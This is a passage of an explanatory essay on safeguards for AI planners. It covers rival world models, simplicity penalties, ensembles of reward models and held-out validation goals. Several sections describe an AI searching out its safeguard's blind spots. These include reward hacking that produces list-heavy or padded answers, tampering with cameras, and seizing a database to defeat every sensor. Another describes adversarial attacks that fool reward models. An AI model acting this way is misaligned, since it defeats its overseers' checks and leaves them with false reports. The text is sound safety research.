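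For a decisive experiment, researchers would train predictors that fit the same Push-T recordings equally well but disagree about where the block ends up after unrecorded actions. They would then repeat the tests with the slippery floor, the shove and the changed lighting, and measure disagreement in pixels of block position. They should also test an ordinary ensemble that receives the block's motion as an input, to separate the effect of diversity from that of better information.

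The rivals would be useful as a safeguard only if at least one of them predicts the longer slide before the pusher acts, and if they disagree more about the plans that a slippery floor would ruin than about the others. If they disagree just as much about plans that are safe on either floor, their disagreement is useless as a warning. If none of them predicts the slide, Khan and Šiljak's objection would also apply to rivals generated deliberately, and it would be better to invest in models that use more of what the cameras record.

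## Whether a simplicity penalty can remove contrived rivals and keep serious ones

A search good enough to find the long slide on a slippery floor can also find a disaster in a safe plan. For any action, someone can write a rival like C, which copies the agent's own model but adds that this one action ends in disaster. Keeping to speeds that the cart has already driven doesn't prevent this, because the exception can apply to a particular run instead of a speed. For example, a rival can predict that the cart will crash the next time it brakes from 1.5 m/s, even though it has always stopped from that speed before. Another rival can predict a disaster if the cart stays parked. An agent that heeded every rival would never act, since some rival predicts a disaster for each of its options.

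### Goodman's grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that fit to observations alone cannot rule out contrived hypotheses. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and was observed before a fixed time *t*, or if it is blue and was not observed before *t*. Every emerald examined before *t* is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, however many emeralds people examine before *t*, but they disagree about the color of the first emerald dug up after *t*.

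Whether "grue" looks more arbitrary than "green" depends on the vocabulary one starts from. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but so would the definition of "green" for someone who grew up with "grue" and Goodman's companion word "bleen", which means blue if observed before *t* and green otherwise. For that person, an object is green if it is grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*. Goodman's own answer was that people are justified in extending "green" to new emeralds because they have relied on that word in many past predictions, and nobody has relied on "grue".

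C is the cart's version of grue, except that the change it predicts depends on speed rather than time. A hypothesis that predicts a change at a certain time is refuted if that time passes without the change, but C can't be refuted until someone drives the cart at 2.5 m/s.

### Weighing each rival by its length and by the loss it predicts

The Bayesian agents described earlier deal with such rivals through a prior weight that halves with each added bit:

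*w*(*h*) ∝ 2<sup>−*L*(*h*)</sup>

Here *L*(*h*) is the number of bits in the description of hypothesis *h*. No description is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight finite. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> predictors can therefore have a description of *k* bits or fewer. There are a great many ways to add an arbitrary exception, so most of the resulting predictors need long descriptions and get very little weight.

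With weights in hand, the agent can compare the loss that a rival predicts with the gain from going ahead. Suppose that driving fast gains 1 and a crash costs *K*. A rival that predicts a certain crash adds *w*(*h*) × *K* to the expected loss. With the cart's weights of about 0.001 for B and 0.00000003 for C, this gives:

| Cost of a crash | Loss from B | Loss from C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.000003 | The cart drives fast |
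| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0003 | B stops the plan, and C alone would not |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 30 | Either one stops the plan |

The second row is what a designer would hope for. The third shows that the penalty doesn't remove contrived rivals for good. A rival that is *k* bits longer than A can stop the plan by itself if

*k* < log<sub>2</sub>(*K* / gain)

This limit is 13.3 bits when the loss from a crash is 10,000 and 29.9 bits when it is a billion, rising by 3.3 bits with each tenfold increase in the loss. B, at 10 bits, starts to block the run when the loss reaches about 1,000, and C, at 25 bits, when it reaches about 34 million. Only between those figures does B block the run while C doesn't. Scaling all values to lie between 0 and 1, as Cohen and Hutter do, doesn't change this, because the gain shrinks along with the loss. A fixed cut-off, such as Bengio's share α, removes C however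 large the loss is, but it also removes any real hazard that takes as long to describe.

The slower run has contrived rivals too, and their losses can cancel those from the fast run's rivals, but only if the description lengths match almost exactly. Counting both seems right in principle, and it is a reason to compare actions with each other and not with an imaginary option that carries no risk. If "a crash on the next run at 1.5 m/s" also takes 25 extra bits, it adds a loss of 30 to the slower run, the two losses cancel and the fast run keeps its advantage of 1. If it takes 26 bits, it adds only 15, which leaves the fast run with 15 more in losses, far more than its advantage of 1. At these stakes a difference of one bit can change the decision, and nobody can assign description lengths that precisely.

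### Charging for distance from a reference model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent penalise rivals without looking at their descriptions. In their version of robust control, which they set out at length in *Robustness* (2008), a decision-maker has one reference model *p* and suspects that it is somewhat wrong. An imaginary opponent replaces *p* with a worse model *m*, but pays for the departure:

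max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*m*</sub> { *E*<sub>*m*</sub>[*U*(*a*)] + θ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*m* ‖ *p*) }

*E*<sub>*m*</sub>[*U*(*a*)] is the utility that *m* predicts on average for action *a*. *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*m* ‖ *p*), the relative entropy, is the average of log(*m*/*p*) when *m* is true, and it measures how fast data produced by *m* would expose *p* as wrong. The price θ sets how cautious the decision-maker is, with a lower price giving the opponent more freedom. The opponent's best choice has a simple form:

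*m*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) e<sup>−*U*(*x*)/θ</sup>

The worse an outcome *x* is, the more this raises its probability.

Suppose the cart's reference model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a crash at 2.5 m/s, perhaps because of dust. If a crash counts as a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 0.1, so an ordinary planner accepts the risk for a gain of 1. The next table shows the opponent's crash probability and the resulting loss after subtracting the opponent's penalty.

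| θ | Crash probability in the worst-case model | Loss after the charge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0027% | 0.17 | Fast |
| 5,000 | 0.0074% | 0.32 | Fast |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 2.9 | Slow |
| 1,000 | 18% | 199 | Slow |

Cutting θ from 5,000 to 1,000 multiplies the loss by about 600. Hansen, Sargent and their colleagues suggest choosing θ so that a statistician with a realistic amount of data would often confuse the worst-case model with the reference. That makes sense in economics, where the data usually come from the same process that the decision-maker will face. But a statistician with any number of records of the cart's slow runs couldn't distinguish a model with a slip at 2.5 m/s from one without, so every value of θ would pass this test.

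Unlike RAMBO's limit, which averages over recorded states and so leaves the adversary unconstrained elsewhere, the relative-entropy penalty counts departures from the reference wherever the plan goes. But it doesn't separate B from C. Both predict a certain crash at 2.5 m/s, where the reference gives a probability of 1 in 100,000, so both have a relative entropy of ln 100,000, or 11.5. For a longer plan, the penalty wrongly favours C, because a model with a single arbitrary exception stays close to the reference. If the operators plan ten separate runs at speeds from 2.1 to 3.0 m/s, B departs from the reference on all ten and its penalty rises to 115, while C departs on one and its penalty stays at 11.5.

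A different problem arises if the reference model is so confident that it gives a crash zero probability. Every model that allows a crash is then infinitely far from it, and no penalty weight θ will make the method consider B. The method suits a decision-maker whose model already includes the hazard but may have its probability wrong.

### How language models write world models as programs

If someone writes the world model as a program, its length is there to count. Language models have made this practical.

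Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, gave GPT-4 a sample of recorded steps and asked it for Python code that predicts the next state and the reward. When the code got a record wrong, they returned that record and asked for a revision. Each revision adds a program to a growing tree. To decide which program to revise next, WorldCoder samples each program's chance of success from a distribution that starts higher for programs that explain more records and shifts down after each failed revision. It stops at the first program that fits every record, or after 50 revisions, and passes a single program to the planner.

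When several programs fit the records, Tang and colleagues preferred one in which the agent can reach a reward, so that the agent would try to reach it. For the cart, that means choosing A over B. This optimism is useful in a grid puzzle, where a mistake wastes one attempt. The same procedure would generate rivals if it looked instead for a program that fits the records but in which the plan ends in a crash.

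One program soon becomes too small for a complicated world. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, asked a language model for hundreds of short programs instead, each covering one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Their world model multiplies the predictions together:

*p*(next state) ∝ Π<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(next state)<sup>θ<sub>*i*</sub></sup>

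Training sets each weight θ<sub>*i*</sub> to make the recorded steps as probable as possible, then drops programs whose weight falls below a threshold. This penalizes useless parts, which is sensible when the records are relevant to them. But a small program with the rule "above 2 m/s the wheels slip" would make no prediction about any of the cart's records, so fitting them gives no reason to raise or lower its weight.

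Later systems consider more alternatives while they learn. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) requests six programs at once that differ in structure, not just in their constants. A numerical routine then fits up to 12 constants in each program, and the planner uses the program that best predicts held-out recordings five steps ahead. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) keeps a pool of programs and, at each revision, tells the language model in which situations they disagree most. *OPINE-World* (2026) extends WorldCoder with probabilities for what each action does to each type of object, so that it explores where those effects are uncertain before committing to a program.

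Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, comes closest to the Bayesian view. The agent weights a pool of candidate models by Bayes' rule and runs the experiment whose outcome they disagree on most. If the best model then predicts badly, a language model proposes new ones from the data. This only partly answers MIRI's old worry that the set of hypotheses may not include a correct one, because the agent adds new models only after a bad prediction.

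| System | Candidates while learning | What makes the final predictions |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | A tree of revisions | One program |
| PoE-World | Hundreds of partial programs | Those with enough weight, multiplied together |
| VisualPatchWorld | Six programs per request | The one with the lowest held-out error |
| Model Discovery Agent | A weighted pool, of up to 24 in chemistry | The heaviest model in chemistry, a weighted average for blood glucose |

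Asking for different programs doesn't guarantee different predictions. Bai and Xiong counted programs with nearly identical predictions as one mechanism, and found an average of 4.5 mechanisms among six proposals. In a two-room task, they placed the simulated agent by the dividing wall, away from the door, and pushed it towards the wall for five steps. Of 48 candidate programs from three language models, 43 predicted that it would pass straight through on every push, and the other five didn't model the wall either. An agent that consulted these programs would have found nearly all of them agreeing on a wrong prediction. Only 21 of the 892 recorded steps involved contact with the wall.

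### Length depends on the language

Program length looks like an objective measure until someone applies it to B and C. If *v* is the cart's speed and *d* the stopping distance that A predicts, B needs one extra line of Python and so does C:

- B: `if v > 2: d = 3 * d`
- C: `if v == 2.5: d = 99`

Both lines are 19 characters long, so a penalty based on character count favors neither, although the cart's assumed bit counts make B about 33,000 times as likely as C. C gets longer only if the planner picks a speed with more digits, such as 2.4837 m/s, so a planner that tends to pick round numbers will produce contrived rivals that receive little penalty.

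Other languages change the ranking. One with a built-in command for wheel slip would make B shorter, and one with a word for "crash at 2.5 m/s" would make C almost free, just as a speaker of grue and bleen finds grue emeralds the simpler hypothesis. Mathematicians have a partial answer, known as the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every hypothesis *h*,

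| *L*<sub>*U*</sub>(*h*) − *L*<sub>*V*</sub>(*h*) | ≤ *c*

where *L* is now the length of the shortest program for *h*. The constant is at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. With enough data it stops mattering, because evidence for a better hypothesis can add up to any number of bits. But that evidence never arrives for a speed that nobody drives, and a translator can easily run to thousands of bits, while B and C are supposed to differ by 15.

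For the cart, counting constants works worse than counting characters. In two of its three main tests, Murphy approximates a model's weight with a standard formula, the Bayesian information criterion, under which each additional constant divides the weight by √*n* after *n* observations. B adds two constants to A, the slipping speed and the lengthening of the stop, while C adds one. After 1,000 records, B's weight relative to A is therefore 0.001 and C's is 0.03, so the contrived rival has the larger weight. Both weights also keep falling as slow runs accumulate, although slow runs provide no evidence about either rival, because the formula assumes that the data constrain every constant. Murphy's agent is partly protected from this because it chooses experiments for which its models make different predictions, and so would choose a run above 2 m/s.

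A simplicity penalty can also fail because of how it combines length with fit. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) selects the program length *k* that minimises λ<sup>*k*</sup> times the prediction error, with λ above 1. This penalty grows exponentially with length when the error is positive. When the error is zero, as it is for A, B and C, the product is zero at any length, so longer programs aren't penalised. A penalty added to the error would still apply.

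A better reply to the language problem is to measure how much of a rival's range leads to the disaster. Suppose B's slipping speed is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 m/s. The records rule out speeds below 1.5 m/s, and any slipping speed from there to 2.5 m/s makes the planned run crash, so a tenth of the original range supports the warning. Now suppose C's crash speed can lie anywhere in the same range, to the nearest millimetre per second. Only one value in 10,000 matches the planned speed. B's share is 1,000 times larger, a difference of about 10 bits, and this doesn't depend on the language used to write the programs. A full Bayesian calculation does the same thing when it averages over a model's constants, and Murphy uses this method for some models of nerve cells. It still requires assuming that speeds are equally likely and that slipping has a threshold, but those are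 physical assumptions that an engineer can argue about.

Using a language that people have already shaped also helps somewhat. Goodman trusted words with a long record of use, and language models learn from text and code full of such words. Bai and Xiong had each model write a library of 24 general mechanisms, from friction to jointed arms, before it saw any task. On a task with a two-link arm, one model never proposed that the fingertip's position follows from the joint angles without the library. With it, the model proposed this three times, and planning success rose from 16.4% to 84.4%. The library slightly narrowed another model's proposals, which stayed close to its entries. A hazard missing from the library is still as hard to write as before.

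### Whether simpler models predict better in new situations

The usual proof that simplicity helps covers familiar cases only. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of cases fits *n* independent records with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which quickly becomes tiny. Since short rules are scarce, it is unlikely that any short rule fits by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all *n* records is wrong on at most a share

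( *L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / *n*

of new cases. For a rule of 30 bits, 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, this is 2.4%. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* states its guarantee for the shortest consistent rule under the same condition, that new cases come from the same source as the records. If no record exceeds 1.5 m/s, a run at 2.5 m/s is not such a case. Solomonoff's theory of induction, which *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) invokes in asking a language model for many concise programs, bounds the total prediction error by the length of the shortest program for the true process. That too counts errors on observations that someone makes.

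*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds a similar gap in explanations of why large neural networks work. The classical proofs link good predictions to the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects from the many that fit the training data perfectly, and no comparable proof links that kind of simplicity to good predictions.

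Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, make the strongest case for preferring simpler models outside the training data. They studied image generators that have to combine features in new ways. The networks could represent many models that fit the training images but behave badly elsewhere, and the one that matched people's expectations was typically the simplest. Their theory covers two situations. In the first, the true model is simpler than every false alternative by a fixed margin. In the second, there is no such margin, but models almost as simple as the true one make similar predictions. The cart may fit neither situation. If the wheels slip, B is true but A is simpler, so the first doesn't apply. The second doesn't apply either, because A is only 10 bits simpler than B but predicts a safe stop where B predicts a crash.

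Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested a practical form of the penalty on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. A coding agent wrote a program for each game's rules. In one version, it also received regular requests to replace special cases with shared rules and to remove distinctions that the evidence didn't force. Later levels put the program in new situations. The scores combine levels solved with the number of actions taken, relative to people, over 25 games:

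| Language model and reasoning effort | Without simplification | With simplification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 33.5 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 44.7 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 51.2 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 69.7 | 73.1 |

Three settings out of four is mild support, and each agent played each game only once. The requests also gave the agent more time to reconsider its program, which might have helped regardless of their content. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level at its highest effort, even in a version that had to keep only a written description of the rules, so a capable agent may not need the prompting.

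For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World produced over 4,000 lines of code and WorldCoder fewer than 100, yet PoE-World predicted better on a rearranged level that neither had seen. It got 83% of the moving objects' attributes right, against 65% for WorldCoder, whose program let the player fly and added bullets that don't exist in the game. WorldCoder's program also did worse on the demonstration both had learned from, with 75% against 93%. It was short because it left out things that the data showed, so no sensible simplicity penalty would favor it, and the comparison is not evidence against using one.

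Murphy's results for nerve cells are similar. In one example, models with built-in randomness had an error of 0.38 on new experiments, while simpler models without it had an error of 7.41. In chemistry, the agent once found the true rate law with three extra factors and still predicted well, so added complexity isn't always harmful.

The cleanest test comes from two programs for the two-link arm that fitted the data almost equally well. Bai and Xiong found that the two runs had selected the same law with nearly the same constants, but one program also stopped the elbow from bending beyond 2.77 radians, close to the simulator's real limit of 2.79. The recorded movements rarely reached that limit, so the extra rule hardly changed the error on held-out recordings. But without it, the planner would command angles that the arm can't reach. Removing the rule cut success to 82.8%, and adding it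 to the other program raised success to the level of the true simulator.

This extra rule resembles B more than anything else in these experiments. It is a correct exception at the edge of the data, but it adds length and improves the fit by almost nothing. A penalty strong enough to delete it would have made the planner worse. The defenders reply that a few movements did approach the limit, and a routine that searched the recordings for such limits found this one. That method needs some trace in the recordings, and writing in a mechanism that left none can backfire. Bai and Xiong added tested code for walls, jointed chains and grasping, but the recordings seldom showed the events needed to determine the constants. The fitted grasp reached 0.40 m, and average success over all four tasks fell from 91.8% to 88.0%. The planner should treat a serious rival with badly chosen constants as a warning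 and keep its main model.

### Simple hypotheses that are wrong in harmful ways

The penalty protects only against false hypotheses that are long. If the cart's wheels slip, A is false even though it is the shortest of the three, and a system that returns only the shortest fitting program drives into the wall. Keeping B with a weight of 0.001 is enough to prevent this when the loss from a crash is 10,000. Simplicity is therefore better used to weight rivals than to pick a single winner.

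The tank fable contains the same danger, since brightness is a simpler concept than tanks. The Arbital page on ambiguous inductions suggests looking instead for a boundary that is much narrower around the training examples, though somewhat more complicated. For the cart, this would be "safe between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, on this floor, with this load". This cautious rule takes longer to state than "safe whenever half the speed squared is below 5", so a simplicity penalty counts against it. Designers can avoid the conflict by putting caution in the rule for acting instead of the prior, as the worst-case methods do.

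Short hypotheses can also raise false alarms. In a fourth model, D, the cart crashes at any speed above 1.5 m/s. D fits the records. If it takes 8 extra bits and a crash has a loss of 10,000, D adds a loss of about 39, nearly four times as much as B. No sensible penalty on length would remove it. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem for their guardrail, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and nobody has bounded how much this would hamper an agent.

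They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. In the cart example, one safe run at 1.6 m/s refutes D, and each faster run refutes the next model like it, including B once the cart passes 2 m/s. Only a run at exactly 2.5 m/s would refute C. Demonstrations therefore work best for removing short false alarms that the penalty doesn't remove, and the penalty is still needed for the contrived ones that demonstrations would miss.

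## Whether the safeguard survives a planner that searches against it

After the agent drops the contrived rivals and keeps the serious ones, it still has a finite set, and the planner searches for a plan that none of them rules out. Safe plans qualify, but so do dangerous plans that every rival wrongly predicts to be safe. If B rules out speeds above 2 m/s, the cart's planner might save time by cornering more sharply or carrying a double load, and B predicts nothing unusual for either. The more plans the planner examines, the more likely it is to find a dangerous one that none of the rivals rules out.

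### How a rare miss becomes a likely one

Suppose a planner examines a million plans, of which 100,000 would end badly, and a check catches 999 bad plans in every 1,000. About 100 bad plans get through. More checks of the same quality help enormously if their misses are independent, and much less if some bad plans fool all of them:

| Number of checks | Bad plans that pass if misses are independent | Bad plans that pass if 1 in 10,000 fools every check |
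|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 10 |

The last column is the more realistic one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems.

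The calculation also assumes that a plan's score is independent of whether the check misses it. If the 100 bad plans score no better than the 900,000 good ones, a planner that takes the highest score picks a bad plan about once in 9,000 times, and searching does little harm. But the error that lets a bad plan pass the check can also raise its score. If those 100 plans outscore every good plan, the planner picks one of them every time. Misses also tend to cluster, because a check that misses one bad plan will often miss similar ones. A planner that samples near the best plans it has found will move into a cluster of misses once it finds one.

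Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how fast the damage grows when a system picks the best of *K* candidates by the average score of *J* judges. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

*v* = σ² ( 1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J* )

Leaving aside any bias that is the same for every candidate, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average. With five judges, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, that limit is 2.9 for a thousand candidates and 4.1 for a million. Even with infinitely many such judges, the limit for a million candidates would be 3.7.

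The growth is slow only because the theorem assumes that large errors are very rare. If the search adapts to earlier scores, large errors must still be very rare given all the results so far. A planner that finds a flaw and keeps returning to it breaks this assumption.

Disagreement between judges can't measure the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function of the candidates to their true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. It is therefore impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the judges are accurate or all make the same mistake.

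### Demski's argument against relying on a mixture

Weighting the rival models, as a Bayesian agent does, may not solve the problem. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure of a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. Demski writes about utility functions, which score outcomes, but most of the argument applies to world models too. If a roughly correct hypothesis is unsafe to optimise, a weighted mixture of such hypotheses seems unsafe too, because it looks like one more roughly correct hypothesis. The mixture might withstand a harder search, but Demski sees no reason to think it wouldn't eventually fail just as badly.

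A planner that uses a mixture may not hedge, because the majority can outvote a correct hypothesis, as in the committee that Bengio and colleagues describe. With ten equally weighted hypotheses, a plan that scores 1 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth averages 0.9, so it beats a plan that scores 0.8 under all ten. When scores range from 0 to 1, doing badly under a hypothesis of weight *w* lowers a plan's average by at most *w*, while doing better under the others can raise it by up to 1 − *w*. Only a hypothesis with a weight above one half is therefore sure to influence the choice.

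Other ways of combining scores avoid this. Demski mentions multiplying them, with the weights as exponents, which gives the first plan a total of 0. The worst-case rules described earlier also reject that plan. These rules address the complaint about outvoting but not Demski's other main complaint, that Bayesian guarantees usually hold only if the set contains a correct hypothesis.

Demski does think that some additions would help:

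- A calibrated learner corrects its own systematic errors. If plans with predicted values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it marks such plans down. This works for errors it has seen many times, but not for extreme plans that it has rarely tried.
- Hypotheses that explain the same data may overlap so much that a plan can hardly please most of them and ruin one. Demski finds this promising but probably insufficient.
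- A quantilizer doesn't take the best plan. It picks at random from, say, the top 1% of plans that a trusted source would produce, so any accident is at most 100 times as likely as it would be under that source.

One commenter on the essay made a useful correction, arguing that the set needn't include the true hypothesis as long as, for every plan that hypothesis would veto, some member of the set would veto it too. This is a weaker requirement than having a correct model, and it suits a safeguard that blocks a plan whenever any rival vetoes it. A crude rival that predicts a crash above 1.9 m/s has the wrong threshold and perhaps the wrong physics, but it still blocks every run that B would block.

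Another reply disputed the figure of one half. If the true utility falls steeply when some key variable is lost, the planner has more reason to protect that variable, even at a lower weight.

The commenter who proposed the veto condition also expected the system to ask a person about any plan on which its hypotheses disagree. Demski answered that questions eventually stop being worth asking. The planner then optimises against the remaining hypotheses, and its highest-scoring plans will probably be unfamiliar, because unfamiliar plans are more numerous and their scores vary more. The veto condition therefore has to hold for every plan the planner could find, which is hard to establish for any fixed set of rival hypotheses.

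### When every rival predicts the same good reading

The veto condition can fail for all the rivals at once if the agent compares them by their predicted sensor readings. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI that chooses actions by such predictions. If tampering with the cameras is easier than doing the task, the search can settle on tampering. Every accurate model will then predict good readings, because the tampering produces them, so the rivals will agree even though the actual outcome is bad.

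In the earlier case, where two theories differ once the recording of harm fails, a cautious agent could take into account the theory that counts tampering as harmful. An agent that compares only readings has no such theory to consider.

ARC illustrates the difficulty with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a number *a* below *n* and passes *n* if *a*<sup>*n*</sup> leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, most composite numbers fail, and trying a second *a* catches most of the composites that passed the first time. But a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. Repeating the test with new values of *a*, which is like consulting more rival models of the same kind, never catches them.

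The Fermat primality test checks whether *n* divides *aⁿ* − *a*. Below one million, 78,498 primes and 43 composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. A number picked at random from this group is composite about once in 1,800 tries. But a search of the group for a number that is larger than 3 and divisible by 3 returns a composite every time, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). The test is as accurate as before, but the extra condition selects its mistakes. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans can likewise select the cases its safeguard gets wrong.

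Better tests for primes exist, and ARC similarly hopes that a predictor's internal workings will always differ in some way between tampering and success. The post gives about a 20% chance that a general result of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. A more practical defence is to add many different sensors and search their records for anything odd. But if a sensor's reading is defined as whatever ends up in a database, an AI that takes control of the database defeats every sensor at once.

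### What happened with ensembles of reward models

The closest large-scale evidence comes from language models. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate a response, then select or train for responses with high predicted ratings. If they do this too much, predicted ratings keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested failed in much the same way.

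Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on ratings from a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. They compared the plain average of the five scores with two cautious rules:

- worst case: min<sub>*i*</sub> *R*<sub>*i*</sub>
- penalised average: mean of *R*<sub>*i*</sub> − λ × variance of *R*<sub>*i*</sub>

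With either cautious rule, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation even when they picked the best of 12,500 responses. The plain average did over-optimise when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When they trained the language model against the ensemble instead of only selecting its responses, they had to combine the cautious rules with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance. They note that the worst-case rule works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, which is close to the veto condition.

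Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using ratings by people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, from five pretraining runs with five rounds of fine-tuning each. The models were about equally accurate on familiar data. When a single reward model chose among candidate summaries, its choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble drawn from different runs.

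But five kinds of exploit survived even in the more varied ensembles. An assistant trained to be helpful came to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers people preferred were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the source. When a model was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the responses far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

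The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues used a neural network to stand in for human judgement, so their test would probably miss errors that such networks share and people don't make.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains the pattern and mostly confirms it. It proves that as an ensemble grows, optimising its average approaches the result of optimising the average reward of all the models that the training procedure could produce. The gap between the two shrinks like 1/√*n* for *n* models. Averaging therefore cancels the models' independent errors but leaves any bias they share. The analysis also shows why hard optimisation makes a small bias serious. If λ is the penalty for moving away from the original model, overrating a response by *N* multiplies its relative probability by e<sup>*N*/λ</sup>. When *N* is 1,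 the multiplier is 2.7 if λ is 1 and 148 if λ is 0.2.

Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on up to 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing answers with all five judges instead of one raised the share that were correct by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how much the scores were overstated. No other way of combining the judges, including the worst-case rule, clearly chose better answers than the plain average. The test had little power to detect such a difference, because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

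Disagreement among an ensemble's members can flag some exploits. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a policy trained on the ensemble's average quickly finds responses that fool some members but not others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each response's score before picking the best, a rule much like MOPO's.

### What carries over to world models

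The mathematics applies here directly because it covers any search over imperfect scores. The lesson about pretraining applies too, since Khan and Šiljak's three predictors all relied on one frozen vision network, which makes them similar to the reward models that shared a pretraining run. Rivals built on separately trained vision networks would probably share fewer blind spots, but they would take more compute to train.

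These reward models differed only by chance, so the results don't show how rivals built to find problems with a plan would hold up under search. The problem is also harder for world models in some ways, because their errors build up over many steps, and because a person can read a doubtful summary before anyone uses it but can't inspect the result of a plan that nobody has carried out. On the other hand, a world model's predictions can eventually be checked against what happens, while people can go on disagreeing about whether a summary is good.

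### Making new rivals for each plan

One remedy is to build a new rival model after the planner has settled on a plan, so the planner can't have searched against it. A commenter on Demski's essay described a version of this in which someone caring for a pet alien thinks of an unusual way to please it. Before acting on the idea, they try to invent a hypothesis that fits everything known about the alien but under which the idea would kill it.

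RAMBO already retrains its adversarial model as the policy changes. A test with reward models gives a better idea of how many rounds this might take. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that one reward model, *R*<sub>1</sub>, rated above average and another, *R*<sub>2</sub>, rated very low:

maximise *R*<sub>1</sub> − λ*R*<sub>2</sub>, subject to *R*<sub>1</sub> being above the usual score

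The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the attacking response was worse in 79% to 100% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the question, and another to responses with gibberish in the middle. The team then added about 1,000 of these examples to the training data, retrained the target model and attacked it again.

After two rounds the attack stopped working. A language model trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual, with about three times as much computation. This is encouraging, but the attack's failure shows only that this particular search found nothing more. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss responses that every reward model overrates, because it looks for cases where two of them differ.

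For a world model, the new rival must be able to represent the danger, and the agent still needs a way to dismiss contrived objections. Retrying also lets the planner search against the safeguard again. If each fresh rival misses one bad plan in a thousand and the planner keeps submitting bad plans, the chance that one gets through is about 1% after ten attempts and 63% after a thousand. The agent should therefore treat repeated rejections as a reason to stop searching.

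### Keeping some checks out of the planner's sight

The other remedy applies the idea of held-out data to goals. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen proposes that designers describe what they want in many overlapping ways, then divide the descriptions into a target goal, which they give the planner to optimise, and a validation goal, which they withhold from it.

For a robot that fetches coffee, the target could be that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The validation goal could be that the house stays quiet, its energy use stays normal and the robot uses the kettle in the kitchen. An ordinary plan should pass these checks without being optimised for them. If the robot's plan fails, the target probably has a loophole, and the designers should rework it. They can't do this many times, though, because revising the target until a plan passes amounts to optimising against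 the validation goal as well.

The simple version fails if the planner knows that a check is coming, since it will then treat the check as one more obstacle. Gillen's answer is to give the agent a conditional goal:

pursue *g* if *g* is correctly specified; otherwise shut down

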